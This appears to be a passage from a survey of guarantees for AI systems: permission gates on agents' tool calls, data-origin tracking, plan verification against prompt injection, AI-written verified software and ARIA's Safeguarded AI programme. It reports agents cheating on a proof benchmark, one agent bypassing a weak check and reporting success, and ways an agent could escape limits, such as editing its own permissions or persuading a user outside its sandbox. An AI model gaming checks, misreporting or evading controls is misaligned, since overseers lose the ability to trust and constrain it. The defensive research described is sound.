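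Monitors and shields also depend on measurements. If a sensor reports a distance of 5 cells when the true distance is 2, the shield will permit a speed of 2 and the vehicle will crash. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the Simplex idea to perception, using a learned component together with a simpler, verifiable one.

### Checking what software agents do

AI agents in offices act through *tool calls*, structured commands such as "cancel booking 123" that other software carries out. A *gate*, a program between the model and its tools, can check every call, just as a shield checks every action.

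Many developers instead put the rules in the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends it only for guidance. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that upgrading a customer-service agent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. A newer model would probably break fewer rules, but that wouldn't guarantee that it never takes a particular action.

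Hong and colleagues also examined 126 requirements for three narrow agents: a customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), 88 of them with only simple checks, such as refusing to cancel a flight that has already flown. The other 33 concerned tone, made-up facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. A language model wrote the list for medical records, so real hospitals might want different rules.

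When the enforceable rules appeared only in the instructions, the agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. The gates prevented these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed, and often increased it, possibly because an agent can try something else when an action is refused. Such rules are much harder to write for a general assistant. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents, and none contained general rules precise enough to check.

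### Permissions that can only shrink

A fixed list of permissions suits an airline's agent, but a personal assistant needs different permissions for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write the permissions but limits how it can change them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and the gate blocks every call that no rule allows. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email, the first rules allow only a search for that email. If the email asks for a summary of recent messages, the language model then proposes new rules that also allow reading and posting messages.

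Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which a logic solver can check. Any other change needs approval. The guarantee is therefore that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval, even if text that the agent reads has misled the language model. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's own request is honest, that outsiders can alter only the data the tools return, and that every call passes through the gate. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the first rules or in what people approve.

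AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. In a test with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of planted instructions that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many of the users' tasks as before. The software approved every request for more permissions in this test, so the result measures how well the language model wrote rules, not what the guarantee adds. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion of permissions, none of the planted instructions succeeded. People who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests, but only 6% of the changes needed approval.

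Other researchers use language models to write permissions before the agent runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for permission rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes gates compiled from company policies. These gates decide in microseconds and accept facts only from tool results and the user, not from the model's own claims. *NOMOS* also reports that a gate that uses a language model to check each call that would change something made conversations take 74% longer on average.

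A *sandbox* is a coarser restriction that runs the agent in an isolated environment with access only to certain files and network addresses. If the isolation software has no flaws, the agent can't directly affect anything else. Which tasks the agent can complete depends on what the operator leaves out. For example, an agent with no internet access can't book a train. The agent can still misuse access that the task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, private data can leak in a plausible message, so it recommends checking individual tool calls as well.

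### Tracking where data came from

Whether an agent should send a message may depend on where the contents and the idea of sending it came from. *Information-flow control* records these origins by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each item as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

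The gate can then enforce two rules. An important action must not depend on untrusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read everything it came from. *Flowsh* (2026) applies such labels to an agent's command line. It also discusses a looser policy that requires an action to satisfy only one of the rules, so private data can go to someone not otherwise allowed to read it if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

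A simple agent soon gets stuck under these rules, because reading one web page makes everything it does afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planning model in named variables. The planning model can tell the software to send a variable's contents without reading them itself. If it needs a fact from the data, it queries a second model that has no tools, and a schema can restrict the answer to yes or no. An outsider who controls the data can then influence the plan by at most one bit per question.

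Costa and colleagues prove that this type of tracking can guarantee *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data never passes directly into anything an outsider can observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that books a room if a secret vote passed, and otherwise does nothing, reveals the result without sending it to anyone. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent had read a secret.

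With these rules enforced, none of AgentDojo's planted instructions succeeded. FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the rules switched off, it completed 6.3% fewer than the simple agent, so hiding the data slightly reduces the number of tasks completed. Neither comparison measures how many tasks are lost by enforcing the rules.

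### Planning before reading

*CaMeL*, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, applies this separation to the entire plan. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program before the system reads any outside data. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to send Bob a message. The program reads a discussion channel, has a second model extract Bob's address from it, and sends the message. As CaMeL runs the program, it tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the security policies.

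*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent makes only tool calls that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but it can't add a step.

A planted instruction can still change the data in a step, such as the address in the example. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources prevents this, but it also blocks the task when nobody has tampered with the address, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on 97 AgentDojo tasks without planted instructions, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The policies blocked 26 of the tasks, and another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user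 wanted.

Planning before reading can reduce the number of tasks completed, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to work on together. CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original version of CaMeL kept task performance comparable on AgentDojo, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the tasks. A request to do whatever an email says is especially hard to plan in advance, because the steps come from the email. Progent can handle such a request, but the user has to approve the new permissions.

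Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to systems with several agents. When one agent passes on text from a web page, the next may treat that text as its user's request. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This restores the guarantee for the whole system, but lowered the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

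On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the benchmark shows only the defence's drawbacks for that model. Stronger attacks would be needed to show its benefit.

### Verifying the plan itself

A plan written as a program can also be verified before it runs. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, turns the plan into a small set of states and transitions, and a model checker searches these for a path that breaks a rule. This can catch omissions as well as forbidden calls. For example, a company may require that every security ticket an agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. CaMeL can't naturally express this liveness property because it checks each call separately.

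CaMeLoT can check only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance, because the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file. It also ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it rejects some safe plans, as incomplete verifiers do. Of the 97 harmless tasks, CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT's checks would have let 51 succeed, but only 42 passed both. CaMeLoT normally lets the model repair rejected plans, but this test did not.

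*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a verified plan with a gate. A language model writes the plan as states and transitions. A verifier then tries to prove that every tool call meets that tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the company's policy. At run time, the gate checks each call against everything the agent has done so far. If the gate blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

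He and colleagues tested the method with four models on 207 tasks, and the agents never broke a rule. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how the method affected task completion.

| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or any broken rule | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

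In the two customer-service domains, the plan helped more than the gate hindered. When working with files and documents, both Claude models completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria than without it, but they completed more tasks without breaking a rule. Planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80.

The perfect record is due to the gate. In a separate test with two smaller models, verified plans alone left 12 and 22 violations on the airline tasks, mostly because an agent can depart from its plan. The record also depends on the formulas that the gate enforces, because He and colleagues used the same formulas to count violations. While checking the results, they found that some formulas were wrong or missing and corrected them. The guarantee also assumes that each tool works as described.

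### What a gate leaves open

All these designs enforce a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based gate, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing the rules with scenarios that other people have written. Even correct rules about single calls can permit a harmful combination of calls, so the gate needs a record of what influenced each action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps such a record across several agents and tools.

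Every action also has to pass through the gate. Shi and colleagues offer a version of Progent that users can add without changing the agent's code, but it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools. Developers can cover those tools by building Progent into the agent. The gate must also run where the agent can't change it, because an agent that can edit its own permission file has no effective limits.

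The designs differ in how far they trust the model. The vehicle's shield works even if the model tries to crash, and a sandbox or a fixed list of permissions also works for any model. CaMeL and FIDES mainly defend against outsiders. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states their shared assumption that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted. A planning model with harmful aims could respond to an innocent request with a harmful plan, and control-flow integrity would still hold. Only the policies on individual calls would then limit the damage. Designers who are worried about the model itself therefore need rules that people have checked, or that neither the model nor a similar one wrote.

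Sending free text to a person is the hardest action to restrict. A gate can check who receives a message and which data it came from, but not whether the message is true or what the reader will do next. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists attacks on an agent's text output among those Progent doesn't address. Hong and colleagues suggest fixed wording for important messages, such as the confirmation of a cancelled ticket. They also discuss a rule that an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. No program can reliably judge whether a customer has explicitly asked. A gate could enforce a stricter rule that blocks refunds until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but it would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

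## Verifying the programs and proofs that AI writes

A gate lets an unverifiable model make every decision that the rules allow. Another approach removes the model from the running system. The model instead writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification. A small checker verifies the proof, and then only the program runs, so nobody has to trust or understand the model.

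### A sorting program and its proof

A program that sorts a list of numbers shows the four steps.

1. **Specification.** People write down two requirements for every possible input. No number in the output may be larger than the next one, and every value must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input.
2. **Program.** The model writes a program, such as insertion sort. This starts with an empty list and inserts the input's numbers one at a time, each just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.
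3. **Proof.** The model shows that each insertion preserves both requirements. Suppose the list so far is in order and contains exactly the numbers read so far. Everything before the new number is smaller than it, and everything after it is at least as large, so the longer list is in order too. The program has added one number and removed none, so the list still contains exactly the numbers read so far. The empty list satisfies both conditions at the start, so by induction the finished list does as well.
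4. **Check.** The model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as the checker in the proof assistant Lean confirms that each step follows from the rules.

Together, both requirements allow only one output for each input, so even a model with harmful aims can't choose a different one. It can still write a slow program, because neither requirement limits running time. Insertion sort may need 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, while better methods need about 20 million.

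In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents start from an existing program and look for a faster one, with a proof that the two are equivalent. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate specification, but the new program keeps any mistakes in the old one.

### What such proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls access to memory and devices, so a mistake in it can expose everything else on the computer. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the work in 2009, reported about 200,000 lines of proof. That is more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code,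 and each person verified an average of one or two lines of code per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof.

At the rate achieved for seL4, verifying the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel would take around 100,000 person-years. The work required has ruled out such proofs for most software.

### What AI agents have verified

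A recent proof about xv6, a small kernel used for teaching, gives a rough comparison. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying the kernel's 6,657 lines of code in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is about 65 lines a day for the two of them together. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, but nobody has to read them because a proof assistant checks them.

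Kaashoek and Zeldovich helped the agents by designing the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. On the other hand, nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and the proof covers the machine code itself, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

One theorem is that when a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors, even if the power fails and the computer restarts. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. The researchers therefore ran xv6 to check that it does answer. They have not proved that one program can't read another's secrets. Their work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard description of the processor, which is the proof's model of the world.

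Compilers suit this approach because researchers already know how to state what a correct one does. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one expert directed a team of agents that translated CompCert and its proofs into Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. The agents had the original proofs to follow, so the six weeks are not comparable with the six person-years spent on the original. Axon is a new compiler. Its developer reports in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) that a coding agent wrote all of it and that he never examined the verified code.

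*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem, but a quick test can rule that out. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the program's own compressor didn't make, such as one designed by an attacker.

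AI systems can also write checkable proofs of new mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, with versions for Lean. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s.

All these software projects are research or demonstrations. They don't yet show that AI can keep proofs up to date through years of changes to a product that millions of people use.

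### Success rates without an expert

Benchmarks measure how often models succeed with little or no human guidance. Most use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. In Lean, the model has to construct more of the proof itself. Anyone who relies on a Dafny proof has to trust the solver, which is much larger than Lean's small proof checker.

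DafnyBench gives a model programs without the hints that the verifier needs, and the model must restore them. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus restored enough hints to pass verification in 68% of cases. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report 96% in *A benchmark for vericoding*, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model reached about 89%.

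"Vericoding" is the harder task of writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions, and normally gave each model five attempts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 whole software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total and a limit of 90 minutes per project.

| Task | Date | Success rate |
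|---|---|---|
| Restore missing hints, Dafny | 2024 | 68% |
| The same | September 2025 | 89% (best single model) |
| Write a program and proof, Dafny | September 2025 | 82% |
| Write a program and proof, Verus | September 2025 | 44% |
| Write a program and proof, Lean | September 2025 | 27% |
| Write all programs and proofs for a project, Lean | August 2026 | 63% (27 of 43, GPT-5.5) |

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that no benchmark for Lean or Verus has become standard, so there is no continuous series of scores for either. The two Lean figures still suggest rapid progress within a year, because completing a whole project is usually harder than completing one function. Part of the gain may come from letting the agents run Lean and revise their work for 90 minutes.

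GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in *Vero*. Its failures were concentrated in the hardest projects, where the agent had not found a few facts about the whole program that many specifications depended on. The average project has 63 specifications, so GPT-5.5 would have completed almost no projects if its failures had been spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

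Agents sometimes made a proof easier by choosing a simpler, less efficient algorithm that still met the specification. They also tried to cheat, and the graders rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications for this reason. The benchmark therefore inserts the agent's work into a fresh copy of the project and rejects proofs that rely on axioms the agent has added.

### What a "verified" program may leave unproved

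A high success rate can also mean very little if the model writes its own specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs from English descriptions. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of those did not state what the output should be, so the verifier had checked only such things as whether the program would finish.

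Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects programs whose proofs don't refer to a separately written specification. Of the programs that passed, 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests, in most cases probably because the specification was too weak. On Rust contest problems that require a complete solution starting from the description, their system solved 7.8%, while GPT-5.5 had solved 5.5%. Contest problems are hard in other ways too, but the low figures suggest that models are much better at satisfying a formal specification than at turning a description into a correct, verified program.

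Experts who work with agents meet the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with its own verifier. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions, but some defects remained. One component that encodes data for a method designed to resist quantum computers was correct for only one of the method's settings. Another swapped values while deriving a cryptographic key, yet all its proofs were valid because nobody had specified the right arrangement. The project also ran 1,600 tests, and its developers credit the combination of methods for the software's reliability. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

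### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro propose having AI systems rewrite what neural networks have learned as ordinary code. Doing so would extend this method to tasks that only neural networks can now do well.

Every network is already a program, since anyone can write out its arithmetic, so the aim is to find a short and readable one. This is possible for the small network that served as an example for the verifiers:

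ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂, 2*x*₁).

The network outputs the largest of four numbers, so a reader can see without a verifier that the output is at most 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But the list of numbers has one entry for each combination of active ReLUs, so rewriting a layer of 300 ReLUs this way could produce 2³⁰⁰ entries. A readable program exists only if the network has learned something with a short description.

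The new program doesn't have to be equivalent to the network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate networks. A decision tree is a series of simple questions about the inputs, such as whether a ball is moving left. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. The proofs are about the trees themselves, so they hold even where a tree differs from the network it copied. Requiring exact equivalence would also force the tree to copy the network's mistakes.

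In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues produced Python code from small neural networks. They trained the networks on 62 tasks with lists of numbers or symbols, such as adding two binary numbers. A program then searched each network's internal states for a simple pattern and turned it into code. This worked for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write a program directly.

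Human programmers could have written these programs themselves. But nobody knows a short program for recognising a pedestrian or answering a question in English. A network's skill at such tasks may consist of millions of small regularities, and code that listed them all would be as hard to read as the weights.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the wider aim of using powerful AI only with guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed putting a "gatekeeper" between AI systems and the world. AI would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. People would review every change to either. Developers would then turn a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to verify, by removing some of its weights or training a second network to imitate it.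 Another AI model would search for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit in every starting situation the mathematical model covers. The network could control the grid only after a verified checker had accepted the proof.

In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be less than one in 10,000. This avoids blaming the system for accidents that would have happened anyway, but the specification still needs a definition of harm for each use.

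The plan also depended on persuading AI developers to accept the restriction. Dalrymple argued that they might if the technology took less than 15 years to develop and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Under some assumptions, each developer would then do best to cooperate as long as the others did. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would help create this agreement.

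In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In its archived *Safeguarded AI* calls, ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams to prepare proposals for the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model had been more capable than expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

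ARIA later dropped its next call for applications in areas such as electricity grids, although existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a less optimistic reason for this decision. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. This turned out to be wrong, and a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people use without it.

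Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by enabling large groups of AI agents to produce verified software and hardware. It will focus first on cybersecurity, with control systems for energy or transport remaining a later goal.

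ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects that will try to verify industrial-quality software and hardware. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone reviews the results and chooses the next target. The attacks are meant to find what the specification left out. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

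This history provides little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work, because ARIA cancelled the work on building one before awarding the main grant. It provides more evidence about adoption, since the plan needed nearly everyone with a powerful model to accept the same restriction, and AI developed too quickly for that. Verified software doesn't need such an agreement, since a power company that installs it is better protected whatever AI developers do. It also avoids the hardest part of the original plan, because a proof about a firewall needs a model of computers but not of people or living cells.

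### Whether verified software makes AI safer

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI models, for two reasons. First, ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies that use only verified programs will lose to competitors that don't. Second, someone can easily turn a model that only writes tools into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out its answers.

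The first point is strong for general assistants, since nobody can specify their task, but much weaker for kernels, compilers and firewalls, which are already ordinary programs. AI makes verified versions of these easier to produce without requiring anyone to give up machine learning. The second point seems right, because a proof about a program that a model wrote doesn't restrict what the model does when somebody uses it as an agent.

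Ammann instead argues for verified software as a way to limit damage. AI systems can now find security flaws that experts missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Finding flaws one at a time helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one that the defenders haven't repaired. A proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind at once. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, teams of expert attackers failed to break into verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that could carry a crew.

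ARIA estimates that attacks using only flaws in code account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with a supplier's products, so most of the cost would remain even if all software were perfect. Attackers would probably use those other methods more.

Verified software can also strengthen the restrictions on AI agents. A sandbox protects other programs only if the isolation software has no flaws, and a capable agent may be better than its developers at finding them. The xv6 proof covers a simple sandbox. An unverified program running inside it can't corrupt the kernel or alter any files except those it has been given access to. The program can still print anything on the screen, so an AI system could still persuade the user to run a command outside the sandbox.
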